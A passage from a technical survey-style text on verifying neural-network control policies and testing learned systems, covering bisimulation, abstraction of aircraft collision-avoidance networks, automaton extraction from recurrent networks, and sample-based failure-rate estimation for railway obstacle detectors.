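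Small errors can also add up over a long run, so a policy that is robust at every step may still violate a safety requirement (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Only three of the methods in the survey's overview table consider more than one step.

A run is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. To prove that every run is safe, a verifier needs a model of the environment that gives the possible next states for each state and action. If the model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real system.

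### Bisimulation

A finite partition could replace the real system entirely if the members of each region had the same future. Computer scientists make this precise with bisimulation. Give every state a label, such as "collision" or "no collision". A relation between states is a bisimulation if the following holds whenever it relates s and t:

- s and t have the same label.
- For every step from s to a state s′, the same action can lead from t to some state t′ that the relation pairs with s′.
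- The same is true with s and t exchanged.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, which means that they have the same label and lead to states that are also bisimilar. Braunstein and colleagues merged the states "normal" and "overspeed" of the train speed monitor for much the same reason, but compared outputs instead of labels.

A program can search for the classes by refinement. It first groups the states by label. If some states in a region can step into a region B with a given action and others cannot, it splits the region. When no region needs another split, each region is a class of bisimilar states. A machine with one state per class, called the quotient, can then replace the original in any question about future labels. The refinement always ends if the system has finitely many states, but it may go on forever if the system is infinite.

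### Timed automata

Timed automata are the best-known infinite systems for which refinement always ends. Their clocks all run at the same speed, and a transition can compare a clock with a whole number or set it back to zero. The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the early 1990s that a finite number of regions is enough. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if they agree on

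- the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest number with which any transition compares that clock,
- which clocks show exactly a whole number, and
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

(Once a clock has passed its largest number, its exact reading no longer matters.)

If two clocks are compared with constants no larger than 2 and 1 respectively, there are 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 areas. The readings (0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) share a region because the second clock reaches 1 first in both cases, although it takes 0.4 time units from the first reading and 0.1 from the second. The readings (0.6, 0.3) lie in a different region because the first clock reaches 1 first, which may enable a different transition. The regions therefore preserve the order of events but not their exact timing.

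The number of regions can be finite and still too large to check. For n clocks with largest numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the usual upper bound on the number of regions is n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2). For ten clocks that all have 10 as their largest number, the bound is about 10^23.

### Two maps with opposite results

Unlike clocks, speeds and distances do not all advance at the same rate. Two simple rules for computing the next state from the current state x show how much the grouping depends on the dynamics. Both use cells of width 1 and label each number with its cell. Under the rule x → 0.5x + 1, on the range from 0 up to (but not including) 4, numbers that start in the same cell always move to the same cell.

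| Cell | Values after one step | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | [1, 1.5) | [1, 2) |
| [1, 2) | [1.5, 2) | [1, 2) |
| [2, 3) | [2, 2.5) | [2, 3) |
| [3, 4) | [2.5, 3) | [2, 3) |

No cell needs to be split, so four classes are enough. If [3, 4) is unsafe, the table proves that a run starting in any other cell stays safe forever.

Under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5, the cell [1, 2) becomes [1, 2.5), which overlaps two cells. Since 5/3 goes to 2, smaller numbers in the cell stay in it after one step and larger ones leave. Cutting the cell at 5/3 gives a left part, [1, 5/3), that goes to [1, 2). This range now contains the cut at 5/3, and 13/9 goes to 5/3, so the left part needs a cut at 13/9. The next cut is at 35/27, and the nth is at 1 + (2/3)ⁿ. Numbers between two neighbouring cuts leave the cell after the same number of steps. For any number of steps, some numbers in the cell take longer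 to leave, so no finite partition is a bisimulation.

The difference comes from where the new cuts fall. Each rule has a fixed point, a number that it leaves unchanged. To find a new cut, the program computes the number that the rule maps to the old cut. Under the first rule, each new cut is twice as far from the fixed point, 2, as the old one, so new cuts soon fall outside the range. Replacing the 1 in that rule with 0.9 makes several cuts necessary, but refinement still stops at eight regions. Under the second rule, each new cut is a third closer to the fixed point, 1, than the old one and never leaves the cell.

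A narrower question can still be answered with finitely many regions. Ten cuts are enough to determine whether and when a run leaves [1, 2) within ten steps. If runs start at or below 1 and all numbers from 2 upwards are unsafe, two regions are enough to prove safety for runs of any length, because the second rule keeps any number at or below 1 in that range. A set that no run leaves is called an invariant. Bisimulation preserves every possible sequence of labels, so it often requires many more regions than proving one safety property.

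### Why no algorithm works for every system

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it follows one linear formula in each of finitely many regions. If it controls an environment with linear dynamics, each step of the combined system is also piecewise linear. In 1994, Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed that piecewise linear maps can simulate any computer program, even with only two state variables. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had shown something similar for recurrent neural networks.

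The simulation stores the program's memory in the digits of two numbers, one for the symbols to the left of the current reading position and one for those to the right. It adds a symbol by dividing a number by a constant and adding another constant, and removes a symbol by multiplying. Both operations are linear once the symbol is known, and the program halts exactly when the state enters a certain region. Whether a run ever reaches a given region is therefore undecidable, because a general method for deciding it would also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. By contrast, a computer can always finish checking a single evaluation of a ReLU network, however long it takes.

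The result requires numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer has finitely many states, but five 32-bit numbers already allow 2^160 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Even if the general problem is undecidable, a particular system may still be easy to verify, as the first rule is.

### Cell-by-cell reachability

Most verifiers therefore settle for a conservative abstraction, which contains a step from region A to region B if at least one state in A can lead to B. Every real run then has a counterpart in the abstraction, so if no abstract run reaches an unsafe region, the real system is safe. However, an abstract run can reach an unsafe region even when the real system is safe, because it may join steps that start from different states in the same region. Such a run is called spurious, and the usual remedy is to split the regions into smaller ones. States in the same region may have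 different futures, provided that all of those futures are safe.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied this approach to two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. A network verifier determines which advisories are possible in each cell of situations. The program then computes which cells the aircraft can reach a second later, and continues until it has found all the ways the encounter can develop.

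VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend. For the proof, the intruder (the other aircraft) flies level, which leaves three inputs: relative altitude, own vertical speed and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. HorizontalCAS advises turns, based on the distance, two angles and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time value. Its flight model allows for imprecise turns, such as a turn at 2 to 4 degrees per second after the advisory "strong left".

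Julian and Kochenderfer proved that both kinds of system can avoid collisions in repeated operation under bounds on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed the bounds far enough, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Their method can also include pilot delay and sensor error. The networks need this kind of check because they only approximate the table of advisories that developers trained them on. The VerticalCAS networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, but they chose the table's advisory only 94.9 per cent of the time.

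The main difficulty is the number of cells. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that an analysis of HorizontalCAS by discrete abstraction took 227 processor hours for 74 million cells, with both speeds fixed.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover all the speeds for which the 45 original ACAS Xu networks were trained. They changed the system so that they didn't have to bound the networks' outputs. Before a network runs, a program rounds the situation to the nearest point on a grid, a step called state quantisation. All situations in a grid cell then produce the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The uniformity hypothesis is therefore true for the advisory by construction, whatever the size or type of the network.

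The search starts from the collisions, which Bak and Tran define as horizontal distances below 500 feet at the same altitude. They divide these unsafe states into regions and work backwards. For each region, the program does the following:

1. It computes exactly which states lead into the region after one second of flight under a given advisory.
2. It runs the networks on the grid cells that overlap these states, and keeps only the cells where the networks would have issued that advisory.
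3. If a remaining cell lies entirely more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) from the intruder, where encounters begin, the program has found an unsafe run. Otherwise, it repeats the procedure from the remaining states.

If no states remain for any of the regions, the rounded system is safe.

The state consists of five numbers (the relative position in two coordinates, the heading of the aircraft that receives the advisories, and both speeds), the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. The flight model favours the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the other aircraft also keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors are perfect. The analysis checks for collisions only once per second.

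Grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees give 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 regions of unsafe states. The factors are the numbers of positions, own speeds, intruder speeds, headings and previous advisories, and the two cases of whether or not the difference in altitude is changing. Bak and Tran used finer grids for some of the results.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Result |
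|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | collisions found, usually in under a minute |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | collision found at an own speed of 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | rounded system proved safe in 32 minutes |
| 200 | 185 | rounded system proved safe in 60.6 seconds |

The collisions in the table also occur with the original networks, without rounding. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system's advisory turns it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input is the cause.

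The safe speed range is narrow. A thousand feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners normally cruise.

The safety proofs apply only to the system with rounding, however fine the grid. Bak and Tran show that as the grid becomes finer, the search eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original. An operator could fly the rounded version, and Bak and Tran suggest it might be attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. They expect the rounding to reduce performance slightly.

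The last row of the table uses larger networks and the same speeds as the HorizontalCAS analysis. The server had 128 virtual processors, so 60.6 seconds is at most about 2.2 processor hours, compared with 227 for the slower method. However, the slower method can allow for inexact turns, pilot delay and sensor error, while the faster one assumed perfect conditions.

Random simulation would have given a misleading picture of the risk. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. The aircraft with the collision avoidance system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

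### Proofs without a time limit

Tools that work forwards often lose precision over long runs. After each step, they enclose all reachable states in a simple shape, which usually includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from this enlarged set and enlarges it again. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, therefore describes tools of this type, including NNV, as limited to finite periods. Even over such periods, they can handle only fairly simple problems. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks use linear or relatively simple nonlinear equations and that no tool had yet verified the spacecraft docking benchmark.

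Using an invariant avoids the build-up of errors. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method in which engineers first define a control envelope, a set of limits within which any controller is safe. They use KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems governed by differential equations, to prove that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. From the envelope they derive a condition on single decisions, and an ordinary network verifier checks whether the network satisfies it. Any network that passes is also safe for unlimited time. Its developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

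A proof about single decisions is enough here because the condition already accounts for the motion. For the car, an envelope would replace the fixed 10 metres with the stopping distance at the current speed, plus the distance the car may cover before its next decision. The method replaces a search over millions of cells with a mathematical proof, but someone has to find a suitable envelope and equations that describe the real system.

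Developers can also train a second network as the certificate that a set is invariant. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts the verification burden without eliminating it, because someone then has to verify the second network.

### Choosing regions from failed proofs

A grid divides the state space at regular intervals, even where nothing relevant changes. Predicate abstraction uses chosen statements about the state, called predicates, such as x ≤ y, and divides the space only where one of them switches between true and false.

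*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applied the idea to learned policies. For each possible step between two regions, a solver checks whether the first region contains a state where the policy chooses an action that leads into the second. Each query contains one copy of the network. Encoding a whole run of L decisions at once needs L copies and soon becomes too difficult as L grows.

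In their experiments, the researchers supplied the predicates by hand, and the number of predicates strongly affected the running time. Using few predicates made the regions large and each query slow, but using many greatly increased the number of regions. The method worked best with a number in between. A later paper by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates. Their program starts without any, looks for an abstract run that reaches an unsafe region, and tries to reproduce it with real states.

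The attempt can fail because the policy chooses a different action. Suppose the policy does not choose the action the run requires in the state x = 4, y = 2, but does in the state x = 7, y = 2, which is in the same region. One remedy is to add the predicate x < 7, which separates the two states. Another is to isolate the first state from all others with the predicates x ≤ 3, x ≥ 5, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3. The program also traces the new predicates back through the earlier steps of the run, so that the abstraction can distinguish states that lead to different sides of the cut.

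A successful proof covers runs of any length from the given starting states. The variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits, so the number of states is finite and refinement eventually ends. The method has no fixed limit on the number of variables, but it needs more computation as the number of predicates and the size of the network grow. It also needs a complete model of the environment, though the model may allow an action to have several possible outcomes. On test problems that included a sliding-tile puzzle, it was the only method in the comparison that proved any policy safe. The established model checker nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs.

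### Making the policy uniform within each region

Rounding the state forces an existing network to choose the same action throughout a cell. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) builds this restriction into training. Developers divide the state space into boxes before training and give the network the box instead of the exact state. The trained network chooses one action for the whole box, such as accelerating a car to the right. A program then computes which boxes this action can lead to, and a conventional model checker examines the resulting finite machine. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, uses counterexamples to guide both training and verification.

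The guarantee covers every state in the boxes if the equations for the environment are correct. It applies to this policy as deployed, with the boxes in place. The number of boxes again limits how many state variables can be used, since a hundred intervals for each of four variables give 100 million boxes. Larger boxes make verification easier but the policy less able to react to small differences.

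States in a box can move to different boxes even if they all get the same action, so sharing an action is not enough to make the box an equivalence class. The rule x → 1.5x − 0.5 contains no policy, yet its cells must be split endlessly.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another way to combine regions with a network. A safety net stores boxes of situations with the advisory from the original ACAS table. The system uses the stored advisory when the current situation lies in a box and runs the network otherwise. Engineers can therefore replace the network's answers in selected regions without retraining it.

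The method in *VESPA* (2026) changes the policy. If a computed set of reachable states extends beyond the safe set, the program traces only the part outside back through the recorded actions. It then adapts the policy in an earlier region, where a different action can still prevent the failure. If the requirement is to reach a goal, the program has to go back much further, because it detects the failure only at the end of the run and any earlier decision may have caused it.

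### Probabilities and learned abstractions

When an environment is partly random, or a policy chooses its actions at random, a verifier can bound the probability of an unsafe run. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the states into polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, and bounds the probability of each action within each shape. The analysis covers a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the predicate method to actions with random outcomes. Its program decides whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit, and repeated runs give upper and lower bounds on that probability.

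Both methods need a known model of the environment. Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez removed this requirement in 2022 by learning the abstraction from runs of a trained policy. A neural network assigns each observed state a short binary code. Thirteen digits, for example, allow at most 8,192 abstract states. Training also produces transition probabilities between the codes and a simplified policy that acts on them. A model checker can then analyse this small model. The experiments used standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, a task with four state variables.

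States with the same code are only approximately bisimilar, so the guarantee is a bound on the error. The small model's one-step error in a state is the largest difference, over all sets of codes, between the real probability that the next code is in the set and the probability in the model. Let L be the average one-step error over the states that the simplified policy visits, and let γ be a discount factor, which reduces the weight of an event for each step into the future. The average error in the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most γL / (1 − γ).

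For γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is 0.099. If the small model is off by a tenth of a percentage point per step, its estimate of the overall risk may be off by almost ten percentage points. Developers estimate L from samples, so the bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The bound applies to the average error, so the error can be much larger in a state that the policy rarely visits.

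### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores a list of numbers, its state vector, between symbols. Two state vectors are equivalent if the network gives the same verdict from either one after every possible continuation. If there are finitely many equivalence classes, a finite automaton (a state machine that accepts or rejects sequences) can reproduce the network's verdicts exactly.

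Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for this automaton with Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*. L* has the network classify particular sequences and builds the smallest automaton that fits the results. The program then compares the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the network's state vectors. If the two classify a sequence differently, the program runs the network on that sequence. If the network's classification differs from the proposed automaton's, L* corrects the automaton. Otherwise, the partition was too coarse, and the program splits one of its regions.

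The method worked well for networks that had learned simple rules. For each of seven networks trained on small benchmark languages, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. Another test used nine networks with 50 to 500 units per layer that had learned languages that need ten states. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155, and they agreed with the networks on more than 99 per cent of random sequences, even those 1,000 symbols long. An older method that splits the range of each unit in two did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and had often produced over 60,000 states by then. A network with many units can therefore have only a few classes of behaviour.

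Some tasks have no finite set of classes. To check whether parentheses balance, a machine must keep track of how many are open, and this number has no limit. In the experiment on this kind of task, each counterexample increased the nesting depth the automaton handled by one, up to eight. The search also turned up an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. Another network made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples of email addresses, but within seconds the search turned up "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted. The extraction then ran out of time, and a proposed automaton with 134 states was hardly better than guessing.

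Every counterexample is real, because the program checks it on the network. But the extracted automaton may differ from the network even when it agrees with the final partition, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. Their method needs no model of the environment because the sequences can contain any symbols in any order.

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, extracts automata without using the state vectors. The work also learns models of environments with random outcomes, which help testers compare policies. Learning an automaton from numerical signals requires first turning them into symbols. Faghihi (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, used decision trees to divide the signals of a simulated autopilot into intervals. Compared with intervals chosen by hand, this reduced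 the size of the learned state machines by an average of 11.6 per cent and improved their accuracy by 18.5 per cent. Requirements checked on these machines hold for the autopilot only as far as the recorded runs represent its behaviour.

If a recurrent network controls a vehicle or robot, the environment restricts which sequences can occur, and therefore which state vectors are possible. Marzari and colleagues identify this as an open problem for verification. Tools usually enclose the possible state vectors in a larger set, because they cannot determine which vectors a real history could produce. They may then report a failure that starts from a state vector the controller could never reach.

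## Testing by sample when a region cannot be proved uniform

When a verifier cannot check a requirement such as "detect every person on the track", testers can still show the system a sample of images, have people judge the answers and estimate how often it fails. The claim about a region then changes from "every member passes" to "every member is equally likely to fail". In this section, the learned state space is the set of inputs. Each region's weight is the probability that an input from real use falls into it. The weights add up to 1 and describe the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs.

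### Weighting the regions

If region i has weight wᵢ and failure rate pᵢ, the failure rate of the whole system is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

A tester who runs tests in every region can replace each pᵢ with the share of tests that failed in region i, which gives a stratified estimate. Pollsters use the same method to correct a sample that includes too many pensioners.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a program that tells dogs from cats to show why the weights matter. The program recognises 95 per cent of the cats and 85 per cent of the dogs. Two testers use 1,000 images each, one set mostly of cats and the other mostly of dogs. In Germany, where the customer wants to use the program, there are about three dogs for every four cats, so its accuracy there is 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7 per cent.

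| Sample | Dogs | Cats | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% | 90.7% | 1.6 points |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% | 90.7% | 1.3 points |
| Random images from Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 0.9 points |

Both testers judged every image correctly but still reported the wrong accuracy. They can correct it without new tests by weighting the images. For the first tester, each dog would count 4.3 times and each cat 0.63 times. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, as the last column shows, because 100 dogs now represent 43 per cent of all use. It also cannot help with a region that has no tests.

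This estimate is right on average even if the regions are not uniform, as long as the testers draw inputs within each region as they occur in real use. Uniformity becomes necessary when they cannot sample this way, or when someone applies the results elsewhere. Suppose the program recognises almost all cats with fur but only half of hairless cats. The 95 per cent figure then holds only where hairless cats are as common as they were in the test. In a country with more hairless cats, correcting the ratio of dogs to cats would not be enough to fix the estimate.

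### How many passes are enough

If a system fails on a share p of the inputs in real use, n tests drawn independently from that use will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. After n passes with no failures, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 passes. The main advantage of sampling over proof is that the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

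However, a test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests. Wiesbrock therefore also gives a formula for tests that tolerate some failures. Suppose the limit is again 1 in 10,000, and the testers want at most a 5 per cent risk each of rejecting a system with half that rate and of accepting one exactly at the limit. They need about 315,000 tests, of which about 22 may fail.

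These numbers apply to the system as a whole. If every region has to meet the limit, each needs its own 30,000 passes, or 4.3 million for the 144 driving situations defined earlier by light, weather, road and object. A limit on the average takes fewer tests to check, but it can hide an unacceptable difference between regions. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which may meet the requirement even though the detector is 200 times as likely to miss people with dark skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately. Confirming a limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million passes per group with no failures.

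### Whether a partition finds more failures

Testers disagreed for a long time about whether partitions help to find failures, which is a different aim from estimating a failure rate. Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor argued in 1990 that partition testing was often hardly better than random testing. In 1991, Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed mathematically that it can be better, worse or equally good, depending on where the failures are.

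Two tests are enough to show all three outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of all inputs fail and there are two regions, with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Two random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The alternative is to run one test in each region.

| Where the failures are | Two random tests | One test per region |
|---|---|---|
| They fill the small region | 0.19 | 1 |
| Both regions have a failure rate of 10 per cent | 0.19 | 0.19 |
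| They are spread over the large region | 0.19 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the test in the small region is wasted, and the test in the large region has a 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 chance of finding a failure. Testers can avoid this loss by allocating tests to regions in proportion to their weights. With one test in the small region and nine in the large one, the probability of finding a failure in the last row becomes 0.654, slightly more than the 0.651 for ten random tests. In general, proportional allocation is never worse than random testing at finding a failure, and it is better whenever the regions have different failure rates.

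The first row requires a region that consists entirely of failures. Among the portraits described earlier, women with hats came fairly close, with errors on 69 per cent of images. They made up only about 1.5 per cent of the dataset, so a hundred random images would contain one or two. A tester who already has "woman with hat" as a region can find the weakness with a couple of images. The advantage therefore depends on defining suitable regions before the test begins, and extra tests in a small region are worthwhile only if the tester has some reason to suspect that region.

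### Weights for a whole railway

For dogs and cats, the weights come from pet statistics. An ODD for driverless trains has too many regions for anyone to look up or maintain a probability for each. Wiesbrock proposes to calculate the probabilities from a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is an ordered description of the things that can occur in a domain, their attributes and their relations. Building and using the extended version takes five steps:

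1. As in the classification tree method, engineers divide the attributes of tracks, signals, vehicles and other entities into classes, and every combination of classes is a region.
2. They enter how often each class of an attribute occurs, regardless of the other attributes. In his example, 10 per cent of the lines are urban and 40 per cent are freight lines.
3. They describe dependencies with simple rules, such as that lines for faster trains tend to have gentler curves.
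4. A program calculates a joint probability distribution that agrees with these frequencies and rules. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, which records the probabilities of each attribute given the attributes it depends on.
5. The program draws regions at random from this distribution and picks concrete values within them. The class "fast", which covers 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then produce the scene.

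Engineers who build a Bayesian network by hand must set the conditional probabilities themselves and revise many of them whenever they add a class. With this method, they change a few frequencies and the program recalculates the rest. The partition is far too fine to test region by region. A track in the example has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and one of two directions. Five classes each for length and curvature would give 50 kinds of section and about 800 billion possible tracks. Because the weights determine how often the program draws each kind of track, a sample can represent them all while including only a few. A combinatorial test suite gives rare pairs of values as much prominence as common ones, so its pass rate does not estimate the failure rate in use.

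The uniformity hypothesis determines how fine the partition should be. According to Wiesbrock, engineers should keep refining it until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each region. The fifth step relies on this uniform rate. If a detector instead fails only above 130 km/h, a fifth of the speeds drawn from the class "fast" fall in the failing range, whether or not real vehicles travel at those speeds.

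He admits that engineers with realistic resources can hardly carry out such a refinement systematically. But he argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, so they should model it as finely as they can, and he reports that experiments support this. The argument is convincing where failure rates differ little between regions. If the share of dogs is wrong by ten percentage points, the program's estimated accuracy is wrong by only one. The argument is weaker for rare and dangerous situations. Suppose a detector fails half the time in a situation that occurs once in 1,000 scenes. This adds 1 in 2,000 to the overall failure rate, but engineers who believe the situation occurs once in 10,000 scenes will add only 1 in 20,000 to their estimate. A situation missing from the ontology has a probability of zero, so it is never tested.

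The published railway model is only a demonstration. It leaves out all dependencies between moving objects, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a level crossing. The research project AI-LOK used a rudimentary version of it to create simulated test scenes for a railway object detector. The next step, according to Wiesbrock, is an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system, followed by a comparison with conventional methods.

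### Classes that nobody has seen

Sampling can also provide evidence about whether a partition is complete. In the coupon collector's problem, someone who receives stickers at random from 50 equally common kinds needs 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225 stickers on average to own every kind. The last missing kind alone takes 50 stickers on average.

Gleirscher and colleagues apply it to their obstacle detector for freight trains. The kinds are the network's classes of "obstacle" images. The stickers are random images from a database of obstacles on tracks. If class i has probability pᵢ, the average number of images needed to hit every class is

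E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) · (1 − e^(−p₂x)) · … · (1 − e^(−pₖx))] dx.

The rarest classes determine how many images are needed to sample every class. Hitting a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 images on average, and a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes about 30,000, even if all the other classes turn up within the first few hundred.

To look for an undiscovered class, the researchers assume there is one with probability pᵤ and reduce the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. They then calculate how many images testers would need to draw to almost certainly get at least one from every class, including the hypothetical one. If the testers draw that many images and all of them belong to known classes, they conclude that no such class exists.

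Gleirscher and colleagues propose this test because ordinary random sampling needs a very large number of images to confirm a small error rate, but the test needs at least as many. The probability that n images all miss the hypothetical class is (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ, which is the same formula that gives the 3/n rule for random sampling.

In this version, an obstacle image outside the known classes is an obstacle that the network has overlooked, so searching for an undiscovered class amounts to counting overlooked obstacles. The researchers' risk calculation assumes that the network overlooks 4 per cent of obstacles. At that rate, only about one run in 10,000 would get through 225 images without finding an overlooked obstacle, so the test would almost never confirm that the classes are complete.

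Peleska and colleagues revised the test later in 2023 to include classes of wrong answers, with separate classes for images of overlooked obstacles and for false alarms. The rate of dangerous errors is the total probability of the overlooked-obstacle classes plus an allowance for undiscovered classes. To be safe, the researchers assume that every image in an undiscovered class shows an overlooked obstacle.

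The researchers had to illustrate the test with invented numbers because no public collection of images of obstacles on railway tracks existed. Their example has ten types of obstacle, and at most two appear at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes for each combination, there are 165 classes of overlooked obstacles and another 165 of false alarms. Each group accounts for 2 per cent of the images, so each class has a probability of about 0.00012. Hitting every class takes 52,617 images on average, and in their simulations 90,000 were always enough. Five batches of this size, 450,000 images in all, gave an upper limit of 2.1 per cent for the rate of overlooked obstacles, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

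Peleska and colleagues conclude from the same simulations that an undiscovered class could have a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000. A direct calculation gives roughly the same limit. If a class had that probability, the chance that none of the 450,000 images belonged to it would be 1.1 per cent. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit is about 1.5 in 100,000.

For comparison, they calculate that an ordinary random test needs 367,702 images. They consider the larger number needed for their own test worthwhile because that test takes the network's internal structure into account. But the figure of 367,702 assumes an error rate of 4 per cent. At the 2 per cent used in their own example, an ordinary test would need only about 188,000 images to estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The extra images are not needed to estimate the error rate, but they give developers a list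 of the classes in which the network fails and how often each occurs, which can guide retraining.

The researchers' main objection to ordinary random tests is that images which look different to people may not be independent samples for a network. This is a good reason to worry about coverage, but it does not invalidate the estimate, because if testers draw the images independently from real use, the results are independent too, however the network processes them. Such images are hard to obtain. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, and real obstacles are so rare that databases contain many staged or artificial ones. Wiesbrock similarly criticises tests that derive the partition from a network's classes, because they presuppose complete and representative data and cannot reveal a bias in it. Without a representative source of images, neither kind of test gives a reliable estimate.

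Assuming a single undiscovered class also understates the problem when there are many rare ones. I. J. Good published a method for this case in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next input belongs to a new class as the share of inputs so far that are the only ones in their class. If 300 out of 10,000 test scenes are alone in their region, about 3 per cent of future scenes will fall into regions without any test. Refining a partition raises this share, because smaller regions contain fewer scenes each. Testers who refine a partition to make its regions uniform therefore end up with more untested regions.

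### A hazard rate for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues also calculate how often a train would fail to detect an obstacle. They consider one such failure in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) tolerable. This is the limit for the second-highest safety level in railway standards, and they justify it by pointing out that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. The calculation applies to speeds of up to 120 km/h, because there were no reliable published error rates for faster trains.

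No single detector comes near this limit, so the design combines six. The train has three modules, each with two channels that use separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, apart from faults in other components, which hardly affect the result.

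The researchers assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, that the channels miss them independently, and that an obstacle or degraded camera data occurs twice a day.

| | Probability of overlooking an obstacle | Rate per hour | On average once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 300 hours |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,500 hours |
| Two modules | 0.04⁴ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 million hours |
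| Three modules | 0.04⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 billion hours |

Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but their inputs (two events in 24 hours, times 0.0016) give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than twice as much. Peleska and colleagues give the corrected value. The mistake does not affect the result for three modules, which is about 300 times better than the limit requires.

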